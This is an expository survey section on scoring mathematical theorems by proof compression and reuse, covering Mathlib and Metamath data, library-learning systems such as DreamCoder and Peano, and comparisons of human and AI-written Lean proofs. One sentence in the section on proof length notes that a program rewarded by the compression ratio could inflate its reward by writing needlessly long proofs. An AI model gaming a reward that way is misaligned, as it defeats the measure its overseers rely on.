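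Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression Is All You Need*, use the term deductive compression for the ratio between the lengths of a theorem's statement and its proof. They measure both lengths in wrapped form, counting each named item as a single symbol. They remark that unwrapped lengths would strongly favour theorems such as Fermat's Last Theorem, which needs only elementary arithmetic to state but the theory of elliptic curves to prove. The ratio is appealing here because a reader who trusts Andrew Wiles's paper can remember the one-line theorem instead of working through more than a hundred pages of proof.

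However, Aksenov and colleagues also give a counterexample, which they credit to the logician Sam Buss. For a consistent formal system that contains some arithmetic, let Con(n) be the statement that the system has no proof of a contradiction shorter than n symbols. Writing the number n takes about log n digits, so Con(10¹⁰⁰) is about a hundred symbols longer than Con(10). But according to Pudlák, Harvey Friedman showed that the shortest proof of Con(n) within the system has length at least n^ε, for some fixed ε greater than zero. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out that this lower bound is exponential in the length of the statement.

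The argument adapts the proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Let D(n) be a sentence stating that D(n) itself has no proof of length n or less. If D(n) had such a proof, it would be false, and the system could prove it false by checking the proof, which would make the system inconsistent. So D(n) is true and all its proofs are longer than n. D(n) follows from Con(n) by a short argument, so a proof of Con(n) cannot be very much shorter than a proof of D(n). However, for many standard systems, including the usual axioms of arithmetic and set theory, Pudlák found proofs of Con(n) whose length is at most a polynomial in n.

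Aksenov and colleagues give the lower bound as the square root of n. (Pudlák's survey gives n^ε in general, and the higher n/log² n for systems with a rule for naming an object known to exist.) With the square-root bound, Con(10¹⁰⁰) might take a few hundred symbols to state and around 10⁵⁰ to prove, a ratio of about 10⁴⁷. Values of the Busy Beaver function give much larger ratios. No lemma or definition within the system can shorten a proof below the bound. But few mathematicians would be interested in any one of these statements, because there are infinitely many and they differ only in n.

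A less exotic example, which Aksenov and colleagues mention, is the statement that a particular formula of "and", "or" and "not" is false whatever truth values its variables take. For a typical formula of this kind, the shortest proof probably amounts to checking nearly all the assignments, and with 100 variables there are about 10³⁰. In ordinary arithmetic, the statement that there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion takes one line to write and a long calculation to prove, and changing the trillion gives as many similar statements as one likes. Mathematicians care much more about the general law for how the count grows.

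A measure could discount work of this kind by counting only the steps where the prover has a real choice. Barkeshli and colleagues observe that many calculations have a single preferred option at every step, so the prover has nothing to search for. The work on the primes below a trillion would then count for almost nothing, and so would proving Con(n), since a program could in principle check every string shorter than n symbols. But checking would still take time, and the discount would also apply to the large computer calculations in celebrated results such as the four colour theorem.

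The ratio also fails in the other direction. To prove that there are infinitely many primes, Euclid takes any finite list of primes, multiplies them together and adds 1. The result leaves remainder 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so none of its prime factors is on the list. In ordinary prose the proof is only a few times as long as the statement. Unwrapping the proof makes it longer, because it relies on the fact that every number above 1 has a prime factor, but unwrapping also lengthens the proofs of many dull statements about primes. A savings score would do somewhat better, since other proofs use Euclid's theorem whenever they need a prime above some given size.

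Aksenov and colleagues try to repair the ratio by accounting for what a theorem supports. Their score follows PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. A random walker moves through the library. With probability α it goes from the current item to one of the results that item cites, and otherwise it jumps to any item in the library, chosen in proportion to a starting score. The starting score combines the proof-to-statement ratio with the ratio of an item's unwrapped length to its wrapped length. An item's final score is the share of time the walker spends there, so a lemma scores higher when high-scoring theorems cite it. Con(10¹⁰⁰) gains nothing from citations because no other proof needs it.

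Buss's example remains a problem, though, because the walker can still jump there. Suppose a library has half a million items with starting scores below 1,000, and someone adds one with a score of 10⁴⁷. Almost every jump will then land on the new item, so its final score will be at least about 1 − α. If α is one half, the walker will spend at least about half its time there. Rescaling all the scores by the same factor makes no difference. If α is close to 1, the walker rarely jumps and mostly follows citations down towards the axioms. Aksenov and colleagues warn that α needs tuning to keep the walker from ending up at either extreme. Capping the ratio or taking its logarithm would probably help more.

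All of these are individual cases, chosen to embarrass the ratio, and a score that misjudges Euclid could still rank most theorems sensibly.

### Whose proofs, and in which system?

Both the savings formula and the ratio depend on proof lengths, which change with the formal system, as A → A has already shown. The proof of Con(n) within the system itself grows at least as fast as n^ε. A stronger system that proves the first one consistent gets Con(n) by substituting n into that general result, so the proof has a length of about log n, much like the statement. Pudlák and others conjecture that in sufficiently weaker systems the proofs grow faster than any polynomial in n. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) explains that a proof in such a system could only rule out contradictions much shorter than itself. The ratio for the same statement can therefore be modest in the stronger system, huge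 in the system itself and possibly larger still in a weaker one.

The choice of proof system matters less when the axioms stay the same. Pudlák notes that the standard systems for first-order logic, the usual logic of "for all" and "there exists", can simulate one another with at most a polynomial increase in length, provided that they allow cuts and can use a line more than once. A theorem that needs an astronomically long proof in one of them therefore needs a very long proof in all of them. But a polynomial increase can still change which of two ordinary proofs is shorter. If a change of system can square the length of a proof, a 10-line proof can grow to 100 lines and become longer than one that stays at 50.

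Changing the axioms can affect proof lengths more. Barkeshli and colleagues describe a mild case, in which set theory with and without the axiom of choice proves the same statements of ordinary arithmetic, and a fast procedure removes the axiom from any such proof. But for some statements of higher arithmetic, removing an axiom can lengthen proofs by more than any computable function. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that even the rough shape of mathematics may therefore depend on its foundations.

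They hope that a picture independent of foundations will eventually emerge, and they suggest that a statement may be important because many systems contain something like it. One could test this by scoring theorems in several systems and keeping only those that score well in all of them. This seems sensible, but people designed all the usual systems to express the mathematics they already had, so their agreement would not be fully independent evidence.

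A more modest reply is to fix one system and compare theorems only within it, but this leaves open what counts as a step. Lean proofs use tactics, which are commands that search for or construct part of a proof automatically. The tactic simp simplifies expressions, and one call to it may turn into many references to basic facts. Aksenov and colleagues found that counting these references made some items look very long because of automation rather than mathematical content, so they counted the words and symbols in the source text instead. This measure also has a drawback, because an improvement to simp can shorten thousands of proofs without any change in the theorems.

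Proof length also depends on the prover. Barkeshli and colleagues define efficiency by the shortest possible proof, but they note that no algorithm can compute this for all of mathematics. In practice, we can only use the shortest proof found so far, and a clumsy prover will make an easy theorem look deep. If a program's reward rises with the ratio, it can even increase its reward by writing needlessly long proofs. Running several provers and keeping the shortest result would reduce this problem, as would automatically searching each proof for shortcuts. The ratio could still fall whenever somebody found a shorter proof, even though mathematicians seldom value a theorem less for that reason.

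## Compression and reuse measured in human-built libraries

The counterexamples to the proof-to-statement ratio concern single theorems. With a library of several hundred thousand results, one can ask whether the mathematics people have written compresses in a way that other mathematics would not. Aksenov and colleagues distinguish formal mathematics, meaning all valid deductions, from human mathematics, meaning the arguments that people find or would appreciate if a machine found them. They argue that human mathematics is the part of formal mathematics that gets shorter when it is written using definitions and lemmas that build on earlier ones.

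The number of formal deductions of a given length grows exponentially with the length. If human mathematics also grew exponentially, but at a lower rate, it would still be a vanishing share of all deductions as length increased. Aksenov and colleagues make the stronger claim that it grows only polynomially, like n² or n³ rather than 2ⁿ. They do not try to locate the boundary of human mathematics, and they suggest that it may be gradual.

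### Strings with and without order

Aksenov and colleagues study how growth affects compression by replacing mathematics with strings of letters. A string stands for a proof or definition written out in primitive symbols. A macro is a named piece of string that counts as one symbol wherever it appears, just as a lemma does in wrapped length. In one model, which algebraists call the free abelian monoid, only the number of each letter counts, so aab and aba are the same string. In the other, the free monoid, the order of the letters matters too. Aksenov and colleagues argue that the unordered model fits mathematics better, even though order matters in real proofs.

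With only one letter, unordered strings are whole numbers written as tallies, and place notation is a very old way to compress them. Writing 999,999 as a tally takes 999,999 strokes. With five macros, for ten, a hundred, a thousand, ten thousand and a hundred thousand strokes, the same number takes nine of each macro and nine single strokes, or 54 symbols, and no smaller number takes more. A sixth macro, for a million strokes, extends the range to 9,999,999 and adds at most nine symbols. The range therefore grows exponentially with the number of symbols allowed. In general, with macros for the powers of b, every number below b^k takes at most (b − 1)k symbols.

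Another example uses strings of a million letters, each an a or a b. If order does not matter, ten macros are enough to shorten every string to at most 55 symbols: five for blocks of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 a's, and five for the same blocks of b's. If order matters, there are 2^1,000,000 different strings, a number with about 301,000 digits. A dictionary of a million macros gives only about 10^(6s) sequences of s symbols, so nearly all the strings need more than 50,000 symbols, whichever macros one chooses.

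Aksenov and colleagues prove in general that if the number of macros of each length grows only polynomially with the length, then s symbols can express every string only up to a length proportional to s. Doing better requires an exponentially large dictionary. They construct one with macros for roughly 2/log r of all strings of length r. This share tends to zero, but so slowly that the number of macros still grows exponentially. The results differ from those for unordered strings because there are so many more possible strings when order matters. In some systems where order matters but the number of strings grows only polynomially, the results are the same as for unordered strings.

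A dictionary can also have too many entries. If every square number has a name, any whole number can be written with at most four symbols, because it is a sum of four squares. But numbers up to a million would need about a thousand names for squares, compared with only six for the powers of ten from 10 to a million. Aksenov and colleagues prefer the powers of ten as a model of mathematics because people can remember only a limited number of concepts.

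### What Aksenov and colleagues found in Mathlib

They tested the models on a version of Mathlib from October 2025 with 463,719 elements, including definitions, lemmas and theorems. Merging elements that refer to each other left 463,661. They treated the items of Lean's core library, such as "and" and the natural numbers, as primitives of length 1. The unwrapped length of any other element is the sum of the unwrapped lengths of everything it cites, counting repeated citations each time. They measured wrapped length in tokens, the words and symbols of the source text. An element's dependency height is the length of the longest chain of citations from it to the primitives.

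The median unwrapped length roughly doubles with each level of dependency height, and there are about 300 levels. The median wrapped length stays between about 50 and 120 tokens over the same range, apart from outliers near the top. Unwrapped length also grows exponentially with wrapped length, by a factor of about 1.3 per token. The largest element, a result in algebraic geometry, expands to about 10¹⁰⁴ primitives.

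Place notation produces a similar pattern. Each power of ten takes ten copies of the one before, so the wrapped length stays at ten while the unwrapped length grows tenfold at each level. In the ordered model with a modest dictionary, by contrast, a typical macro contains no other macro, so almost all macros would have a height of 1. With the exponentially large dictionary there would be many levels, but the wrapped length would grow as the square of the height.

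Mathlib fits the unordered model imperfectly. In place notation, every macro has the same wrapped length, so wrapped length cannot predict unwrapped length, whereas in Mathlib it does. To account for this, Aksenov and colleagues suppose that Mathlib mixes macros with ordinary elements, for which the model predicts such a relation. But they can't say which elements are the macros. Counting every element as a macro includes many trivial ones, and keeping only the elements that work like definitions gives little compression. They regard finding the right set as a deep open problem. Their graph records how often one element cites another but not in what order, so they can compare the models only indirectly, through growth rates.

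### Would a worthless library look the same?

A library would probably look compressible in any case, because people write it to be manageable. Contributors split up proofs that get too long, which is enough to keep wrapped length flat, and Aksenov and colleagues find this flatness unsurprising. If elements at each level also tend to cite at least two substantial items from the level just below, unwrapped length has to grow exponentially.

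Mathlib's flat wrapped length and growth of one bit a level are weak evidence that its mathematics is interesting, because a library of worthless statements could show the same pattern. Barkeshli and colleagues use AND statements to illustrate worthless mathematics. Suppose that a library names each of these statements and builds the next ones from pairs of those names. Each statement then takes three symbols to write at any level, while its unwrapped length roughly doubles with each level.

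A proper comparison would need a sample of mathematics that nobody had selected, and there isn't one. Aksenov and colleagues offer an argument instead, based on their example of formulas of "and", "or" and "not" that are always false. Complexity theorists expect the proofs for typical formulas of this kind to be exponentially long whatever definitions one introduces, so formal mathematics would contain vast regions that no library can compress. According to Aksenov and colleagues, a radical shortening of such proofs would contradict P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that for some problems it is easy to check a solution but hard to find one. (Strictly speaking, ruling out short proofs takes a stronger conjecture, NP ≠ coNP, and even that concerns the hardest formulas and not the typical ones.)

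If the expectation is right, compressibility excludes a lot of formal mathematics, and most of what it excludes probably interests no one. Compressibility could therefore be necessary for human interest, but the library of AND statements shows that it is not sufficient.

### From compression to a score

Aksenov and colleagues nevertheless propose compression as a guide for programs that explore mathematics. They define the reductive compression of an element u as

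T₀(u) = (unwrapped length of u) / (wrapped length of u)

where both lengths include the statement and the proof. A program could track the average T₀ as it moves from one region to another and stay where it is high. Barkeshli and colleagues similarly suggest that a discovery program might rank its proposals by how much each one compresses the proofs it already has.

Aksenov and colleagues warn that T₀ could bias a program towards abstraction for its own sake. This risk is visible in one of their own examples, Mathlib's theorem that zero is infinitesimal in the hyperreals, an extension of the real numbers with infinitely small quantities. Its wrapped length is 8 and its unwrapped length is 3.6 × 10³¹, so its T₀ is about 4.5 × 10³⁰. The theorem is trivial, but it scores well because the hyperreals take so much work to construct.

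In their PageRank-style refinement, which is meant to reward elements that support others, the starting score for the random walk is

J₀(u) = βT₀(u) + (1 − β)I₀(u)

where I₀ is the proof-to-statement ratio, β is a number between 0 and 1, and both scores have first been brought to comparable scales. When the walker follows a citation from u, it goes to v with probability w(u, v)/W(u), where w(u, v) is the number of times u cites v and W(u) is the total number of citations u makes.

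*Compression Is All You Need* does not compare either score with human judgments of interest, and Aksenov and colleagues list a systematic comparison as future work. The paper shows that Mathlib has the structure their theory predicts, but not that the best mathematics in Mathlib has more of that structure.

### What a reuse count finds

The simplest measure of a result's role in a library is the number of other items that cite it. In *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) counted citations in a February 2026 version of Mathlib, which had 308,129 declarations and 8.4 million links between them. Eq.refl, the axiom that everything is equal to itself, was the second most cited declaration, with 69,580 citations. The Chinese remainder theorem, which is about finding a number with given remainders, wasn't in the top hundred. Li and colleagues conclude that network centrality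 measures technical utility rather than mathematical depth.

Much of this is due to Lean. When a contributor writes a + 0 = a, Lean adds references to the declarations that give + and 0 their meaning. These automatic insertions make up 74.2% of all links. Lean also generates separate additive versions of many theorems about multiplication, where a textbook would just write "similarly". The PageRank-style walk of Aksenov and colleagues also follows citations in Lean's internal representation, so many of its steps probably follow links that no contributor wrote.

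Some of the most cited declarations matter to mathematicians, including the definitions of category, topological space and the real numbers, but a reuse count mixes them with the machinery of a programming language. Leaving out the automatic links would probably help. However, 43.9% of all links arise only from proofs and 8.1% only from statements, so a reuse count mostly reflects what people needed to complete their proofs.

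Basic features of the graph depend on how one builds it. Li and colleagues find a maximum depth of 84 among the declarations, while Aksenov and colleagues found roughly 300 levels in an earlier version of the same library.

### Can a machine find the same lemmas?

Metamath proofs spell out every step, which avoids the problem of hidden links. Wernhard and Zombori studied 27,233 theorems that form the core of Metamath's main library. They treated each proof as a tree and measured its size by counting the tree's edges. The median size is 12 as written and about 3 × 10⁵⁴ when fully expanded, so the enormous unwrapped lengths in Mathlib are not just an artefact of Lean.

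They then tested whether a compression program would find the same lemmas as people. They took 17 theorems, mainly from logic and set theory, and expanded their proofs until no lemmas were left. The resulting trees had a total size of about 5 × 10²². The program replaced the most common pair of adjacent symbols with a new name, and repeated this until no pair occurred more than once. Later steps removed names that saved nothing and merged duplicates. This left 534 named proofs with a total size of 3,017. The human version has 690 named proofs with a total size of 2,302, so the program's version was about 30% larger.

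Excluding the 17 theorems themselves, 34% of the formulas in the machine's version were already in the Metamath library. This is fairly good evidence that compression picks out some of the same lemmas as people do, because the program had no access to the human names or statements. However, the expanded proofs came from human ones. When a human proof cites a lemma ten times, its expansion contains ten copies of the lemma's proof, which the program is likely to detect. Part of the program's success is therefore recovering structure that people had put there. Starting from proofs by a prover that had never used human lemmas would be a harder test.

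When Wernhard and Zombori ran the program on the human proofs as they stood, it compressed them further than people had, reducing their total size by another 7%. The reduction was 4% in basic algebra and 30% in one part of set theory. The program added more than 10,000 lemmas, many of which it rarely used. Wernhard and Zombori think some of the heavily used ones might be worth adding to the library, although most of the examples they list just combine two existing theorems. They also report that an earlier program by Vyskočil, Stanovský and Urban, which compressed formulas by inventing definitions, seldom produced definitions that a mathematician would find interesting.

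The general pattern of reuse is weak evidence of taste. In the human library, a few theorems are cited very often and most are cited rarely, and the tail of this distribution roughly follows a power law. Wernhard and Zombori fitted power laws separately to the human and machine arrangements of 3,287 proofs. The two sets of curves were strongly correlated and showed no clear difference, so a program could reproduce this feature of human mathematics without being able to tell which theorems matter.

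### Compression inside single proofs

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares proofs written by people with proofs written by AI systems. The unit of analysis is the single proof, and the lemmas are the intermediate claims that an author proves and then uses to prove the theorem.

The method compares three sizes for each proof. The first is its size after replacing every use of an intermediate claim with a copy of that claim's proof. The second is its size when only the author's claims that save space are kept. The third is its size if every repeated piece worth naming had a name. The reduction from the first size to the second is what the author achieved, and the reduction from the first to the third is what was available. Aryal measures both reductions in bits, where one bit means halving the proof's size. If the sizes are 64, 32 and 16, the author achieved one of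 the two available bits, a realized share of 50%. For a whole collection, the realized share is the total bits achieved divided by the total bits available.

Aryal also checks whether authors state claims that make a proof longer, as any claim with a single use does.

The main sample of AI-written proofs consists of 96 projects chosen at random from the 524 in OpenAI's library. Aryal also tested some smaller AI-written collections, including a formalization of sphere packing that Math Inc.'s system Gauss produced. Because reviewers polish Mathlib's proofs, Aryal added two human research projects as a second baseline.

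| Source of the proofs | Realized share, all proofs | Realized share, proofs without automation | Proofs that are larger with their claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73% | 86% | 13% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 82% | 26% |
| OpenAI's library | 31% | 55% | 40% |
| Sphere packing by Gauss | 14% | 33% | 50% |

The AI-written proofs state many claims that save no length, and they leave repeated pieces unnamed. Automation accounts for part of the difference. A tactic such as omega, which settles questions of integer arithmetic, writes a long and repetitive certificate into the proof, and the author cannot name anything inside it. OpenAI's proofs call automation about five times as often as Mathlib's, so the comparison is fairer with automation excluded. Aryal found no real difference between human research projects and Mathlib on that comparison, while OpenAI's projects remained clearly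 below both. The human research sample is small, with 11 compiled projects from two efforts.

The available compression is also small. It averages 0.039 bits in a Mathlib proof, so naming every worthwhile piece would shorten a typical proof by less than 3% compared with using no claims. Almost all the compression that Aksenov and colleagues measured must therefore come from citing other theorems. When Aryal treated each project's own lemmas as claims, the difference between OpenAI's library and Mathlib was no longer significant.

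People do not seem to pursue this kind of compression very far either. Mathlib's proof that the Cartan matrix of E₈, an 8-by-8 matrix, has determinant 1 takes 561,653 steps, and naming its repeated pieces would reduce it to 21,052. Aryal also found that proofs that reuse claims of the form "if A then B" left less room for compression than proofs that reuse only simpler claims, and suggests that authors introduce these "if A then B" claims for the sake of abstraction.

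The measure would miss much of the benefit of abstraction, because it only counts pieces that are identical. A mathematician's lemma usually covers several different cases with one general statement. An author who replaces five similar arguments with one general lemma may help the reader a great deal and still get no credit. People had chosen the problems behind all these proofs, including OpenAI's, so the results concern how an author arranges a proof and are little help in judging which theorems are worth proving.

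### When the search for value requires trivia

Without a reliable score, a program might try to cover the valuable theorems by generating many candidates and using a proof checker to remove the errors. *Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies what such a program can guarantee. Its model has a set F of valid statements, which the checker recognises, and a smaller set H of valuable ones, which the program cannot access directly. An opponent reveals part of H, called the literature, one statement at a time. The literature's density α is the share of H that it contains. In each round the program must output a new statement, which may be valuable, trivial (valid but worthless) or false. The program's coverage is the share of H that it eventually produces.

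A perfect checker prevents the program from outputting anything false, but Li and colleagues prove that, in the following sense, it does not help the program tell valuable statements from trivial ones. Suppose the program must eventually output all the valuable statements it has not yet seen and nothing else. It can succeed for exactly the same collections of possible sets H with a checker as without one. With a checker, it can at least output every valid statement it has not seen, which includes everything valuable but also a great many trivial statements.

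Limiting a program's trivial output also limits its coverage of valuable mathematics. In a family of hard cases constructed by Li and colleagues, a program that may output only finitely many trivial statements can guarantee a coverage of at most α/2, where α is the share of valuable mathematics recorded in the literature. If it may output infinitely many, the best possible coverage rises to 1 − α/2. When α is 20%, these figures are 10% and 90%.

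The reason is that two different sets H can lead to the same literature. Some unrecorded statements are valuable under one set and worthless under the other, so a program that keeps outputting them will produce trivia forever if the second set is the true one. A program that avoids them is confined to the literature, where the opponent can reveal half of the statements before the program reaches them, leaving it α/2. A program that also works through the doubtful statements can gain the unrecorded share, 1 − α, for a total of 1 − α/2.

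The trivia can be as rare as about √N statements among the first N outputs, which is a thousand in the first million, and the proportion keeps falling as N grows. This makes the result less alarming than it sounds. The result also concerns the limit of an endless process against an adversary, so it can't be used to estimate how much trivia a real program would produce in a year.

Li and colleagues apply their results to the string models of Aksenov and colleagues. For certain structured families in the unordered model, a single suitable example rules out the misleading alternatives, and the program need not output any trivial statements. In the ordered model, they construct pairs of candidates that force a trade-off between coverage and avoiding trivial statements. In an extreme case, finitely many trivial statements give a coverage of 0 and infinitely many give full coverage. If human mathematics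 resembled the unordered model, and a program were given the kind of structure in advance, it might avoid the flood of trivial statements. The Mathlib data do not settle this, because the library of AND statements would fit the unordered model just as well.

Li and colleagues conclude that a program has to learn taste from examples and cannot get it from a checker. An intrinsic proxy uses proofs and dependencies as well as the checker's verdict. But if it is computed from the formal system alone, each statement's score is the same whichever set H is the true one, so the scores cannot be used to identify H. Using the proxy means assuming in advance that valuable statements are the ones that score well. A score computed on Mathlib does contain information about H, but only because people chose what to put in Mathlib.

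## Experiments with programs that build their own libraries

A program can build its own library by starting from a few primitives, solving problems, and extracting pieces of its solutions to reuse on later problems. Researchers call this library learning. If such a program kept much the same pieces as people do, that would be evidence that compression or reuse captures part of human taste. However, in all the experiments described here, people picked the problems or designed the way of generating them.

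### How DreamCoder grows a library

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that writes computer programs instead of proofs. This makes less difference than it might seem, because a function that later programs can call by name plays the same role as a lemma. A typical task consists of a few examples, such as the list 3, 1, 2 with the answer 1, 2, 3, and the system has to find a program that gives the right answer every time. It works in cycles of three phases:

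1. Wake: the system searches for programs that solve the tasks, starting with those that a neural network rates as most probable, and keeps up to five solutions for each task.
2. Abstraction: it rewrites the solutions in equivalent forms, looks for fragments that shorten the solutions taken together, and adds the best ones to the library until no further addition helps.
3. Dreaming: it trains the neural network on its past solutions and on tasks made from random programs that use the current library.

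In the abstraction phase, the system tries to minimise this quantity:

−log P(L) + Σ min [−log P(x | ρ) − log P(ρ | L)]

Here L is the library and −log P(L) is its length in bits. The sum is over the tasks x, and the minimum is over the rewritten solutions ρ for each task. The term −log P(ρ | L) is the length of ρ written with the library's functions. For tasks with inputs and outputs, P(x | ρ) is 1 when ρ solves the task, so its logarithm is 0. The total is then the description length of the library plus that of the solutions written with it.

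Suppose that a program for doubling every number in a list takes 20 symbols, and so does a program for subtracting 1 from every number. In each program, 15 symbols are for going through the list and 5 specify what to do with each number. If the library stores the 15-symbol part under the name "map", each program shrinks to 6 symbols, one for the name and 5 for the operation, and the total including the library falls from 40 to 15 + 6 + 6 = 27.

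DreamCoder found `map` from these two tasks (the symbol counts are only for illustration). The shared part was not visible in the programs as first written, so the system had to consider about 10¹⁴ ways of rewriting them, which it stored in a data structure with about a million nodes. Aryal's measure of compression inside proofs would miss a shared part like this because it only counts exact repetitions.

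New functions can also build on earlier ones. In an experiment with 109 training tasks on lists, DreamCoder learned a function that filters a list, used it to build one that finds the largest element, and used that to build one that finds the nth largest. It then sorted lists by taking the largest element, the second largest and so on. The sorting program takes five function calls with the library and 32 without it. Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding the longer version by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years.

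They describe the difficulty of a search as roughly its breadth raised to the power of its depth. With 10 functions there are 10³² possible sequences of 32 calls, while with 30 functions there are only about 24 million sequences of five calls. A larger library adds options at every step, as Barkeshli and colleagues warned, but it can still make the search smaller overall by shortening the solutions. The neural network then reduces the number of options worth trying.

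Compressing solutions also appears to work better than storing them whole. Ellis and colleagues compared their full system with versions that stored whole solutions, versions without the neural network or without library learning, and several other methods. The full system solved the most new tasks in every comparison. In two domains, drawing pictures and building toy towers, it solved nearly all of them, while no alternative solved more than 60%.

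### Familiar concepts from familiar tasks

In one experiment, Ellis and colleagues took 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from revision sheets for American school and medical-entrance exams, and gave DreamCoder numerical data that obeyed each one. The system began with only arithmetic and a few general operations on lists. After eight cycles it had learned 93% of the laws and identities. Its library contained vector sums, lengths and inner products, and an inverse-square pattern that it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force.

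The other experiment gave DreamCoder 20 introductory programming exercises, a minimal set of operations from the 1959 version of Lisp, and a way to define recursive functions. DreamCoder solved all 20 after about five days on 64 processors. It reinvented fold, which combines a list into a single result, and unfold, which grows a list from a starting value, and defined its other recursive functions in terms of these two. Computer scientists had already worked out that fold and unfold are, in a precise sense, the most basic operations of this kind.

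DreamCoder had not seen any of these concepts, so this is good evidence that compression can find the ideas that organise a given set of tasks, but much weaker evidence that it can find which ideas matter in mathematics as a whole. Inner products save space across the 60 formulas because many of them involve vectors, and the formulas were on the revision sheets because teachers thought them worth learning. Sixty arbitrary formulas would probably have led to a library with no recognisable concepts.

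DreamCoder invents tasks in its dreaming phase, but uses them only to train its neural network. Its objective sums over the tasks that people supplied, so the invented tasks do not directly affect what enters the library. Ellis and colleagues note that people choose and even invent their own tasks, sometimes out of curiosity or for aesthetic reasons, and they call building programs that do this an important next step. A useful control would be to generate the 60 formulas at random from the same primitives and see whether anything like vector algebra still appeared.

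### Peano and school algebra

*Peano* (Poesia and Goodman, 2022) applies library learning to beginning algebra. Peano is a formal language with an environment in which a program can search for solutions. It later became the environment for Minimo, a system that makes its own conjectures. In proof assistants such as Lean, a program may have infinitely many valid next steps, because a single step can introduce an expression of any size. Peano only allows steps that apply one axiom or function to objects already in the solution, so a program can list every valid step and choose one. Large expressions take several steps to build. This restriction prevents a program from proving a lemma in the middle of a proof or working backwards from the goal.

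The exercises came from five sections of the algebra course on Khan Academy, an educational website:

1. Evaluating expressions, such as 10 × (5 − 2)
2. Combining like terms, as in (x + 3) − 2
3. One-step addition and subtraction equations, such as x + 5 = 8
4. One-step multiplication and division equations
5. Two-step equations, such as 3x − 1 = 2

Poesia and Goodman turned exercises from the site into templates, added some of their own, and filled them all with random numbers. Their program received the problems in random order. It used reinforcement learning to improve its choice of steps and was rewarded only for complete solutions.

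Without a way to add to its tools, the program learned the first two sections, where solutions take up to six steps, and then got stuck. Solutions in the third section can take nine steps, and a program choosing steps at random has about a 10⁻¹² chance of finding the shortest solution to x + 1 = 2. The program therefore almost never found a solution to learn from.

Poesia and Goodman then let the program create tactics, which in Peano are named sequences of steps with gaps for the arguments. The program cuts its past solutions into every possible run of two or more consecutive steps and compares runs of the same length. If two runs apply the same axioms in the same order, it forms the most specific pattern that covers both, with a parameter wherever their arguments differ. Each pattern t gets the score

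u(t) = m(t) · (|t| − 1) / p(t)

where m(t) is the number of runs it covers, |t| is its number of steps and p(t) is its number of parameters. The program adds every pattern that scores above a threshold to its list of possible steps, and rewrites its old solutions to use them.

For example, one tactic applies the axiom a + 0 = a and then substitutes the result into an earlier equation. It has two steps and two parameters, the expression and the equation, so if it covered 40 runs it would score 40 × 1/2 = 20. Unlike the savings formula, Peano's score leaves out the space needed to store the pattern and is instead lower for patterns with more parameters.

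With tactics, the program eventually solved all the problems in the five sections. At one stage of training it had 18 tactics and could solve a one-step equation in three steps, by adding a number to both sides, simplifying the left side and then simplifying the right. The chance of finding this solution at random was 1.28 × 10⁻⁶, roughly a million times higher than with the axioms alone. Later it learned a tactic that solved such equations in one step, and it could then solve two-step equations in two steps.

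### Did Peano recover the human curriculum?

Because tactics can use other tactics, they imply an order in which to teach the problems. Poesia and Goodman placed one problem before another if the later problem's solution depends on all the same tactics and at least one more. Many complete orderings satisfy this rule, so they sampled 100 and compared each with the order of the Khan Academy sections by counting inversions, which are pairs of problems in the wrong order. For example, three problems from sections 1, 3 and 2, in that order, contain one inversion.

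The orderings based on tactics had significantly fewer inversions than random ones, though the agreement was only partial. For example, x + 0 = 2 can come at the start because a single axiom solves it, even though it belongs with the one-step equations. Poesia and Goodman also used the implied order to divide the problems into three blocks and trained a second program on them, adding a block whenever the program was solving 90% of its problems. It learned faster than the original program had, most clearly on the two-step equations.

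This result is encouraging, but random order is a low standard. The later sections have longer solutions, so sorting the problems by solution length would probably also have reduced the number of inversions, but Poesia and Goodman did not make that comparison. They also wrote the axioms with these exercises in mind. Commutativity, for instance, only applies to a sum already in the solution, which spares the program many pointless steps. More importantly for the question of taste, a curriculum orders material that somebody has already decided is worth learning.

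### When one use is enough

Poesia and Goodman end by noting a limitation of their method, which is that Peano identifies a useful tactic only after many uses, while mathematicians can often see the value of an idea from a single example. They mention Paul Erdős's lower bound on Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a group must be to guarantee that it contains a uniform subgroup of a given size.

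For example, suppose we flip a fair coin for each pair among 100 people to decide whether they know each other. There are about 1.73 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten people, and the chance that a given ten all know each other or are all strangers is 2/2⁴⁵. The expected number of such groups is therefore about 0.98. Because this average is less than 1, at least one outcome of the coin flips must contain no such group, though the proof doesn't show how to find that outcome.

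Proving that something exists by choosing at random is now called the probabilistic method, and mathematicians use it throughout combinatorics. But when the proof appeared, a program that counted uses would have had no basis for keeping the idea. Peano proposes a tactic only after finding two similar runs of steps, and the savings formula gives −1 to any lemma used only once. Poesia and Goodman ask what makes parts of such a proof surprising and interesting, and leave the question open. Part of the answer may be that readers already know other problems on which the idea might work. A score could try to imitate this by estimating future uses, but the estimate would depend on assumptions about which problems the program would meet.

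### Learning lemmas from human choices

DreamCoder and Peano decide what to keep by counting what it saves, but a program can also learn the choice from people. In *REFACTOR*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to extract lemmas from Metamath proofs. To make the training data, they took proofs written by people and replaced citations of a lemma with the lemma's own proof. One such lemma is a1i, which takes a proved statement A and gives B → A. The network had to mark which steps of the expanded proof had come from the lemma.

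The dataset contained about 124,000 expanded proofs, and no lemma in the test set had been a target in training. The largest network classified 85.6% of individual steps correctly. It got every step right in 19.6% of roughly 6,000 test proofs, and so recovered exactly the lemma that people had used. A network with about a fiftieth as many parameters did this in only 2.3% of them, which suggests that still larger networks would do better.

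Zhou and colleagues compare the 19.6% with 1.7% for a method based on frequency. That method collected the 1,923 theorems it could extract most often from the expanded proofs, and 1.7% of them were actual theorems in the Metamath library. The comparison does not show that learning from people works ten times better than compression, because the 19.6% is a share of proofs and the 1.7% is a share of candidate theorems. The frequency method was also quite crude, and a far larger share of what Wernhard and Zombori's compression program found was already in the library.

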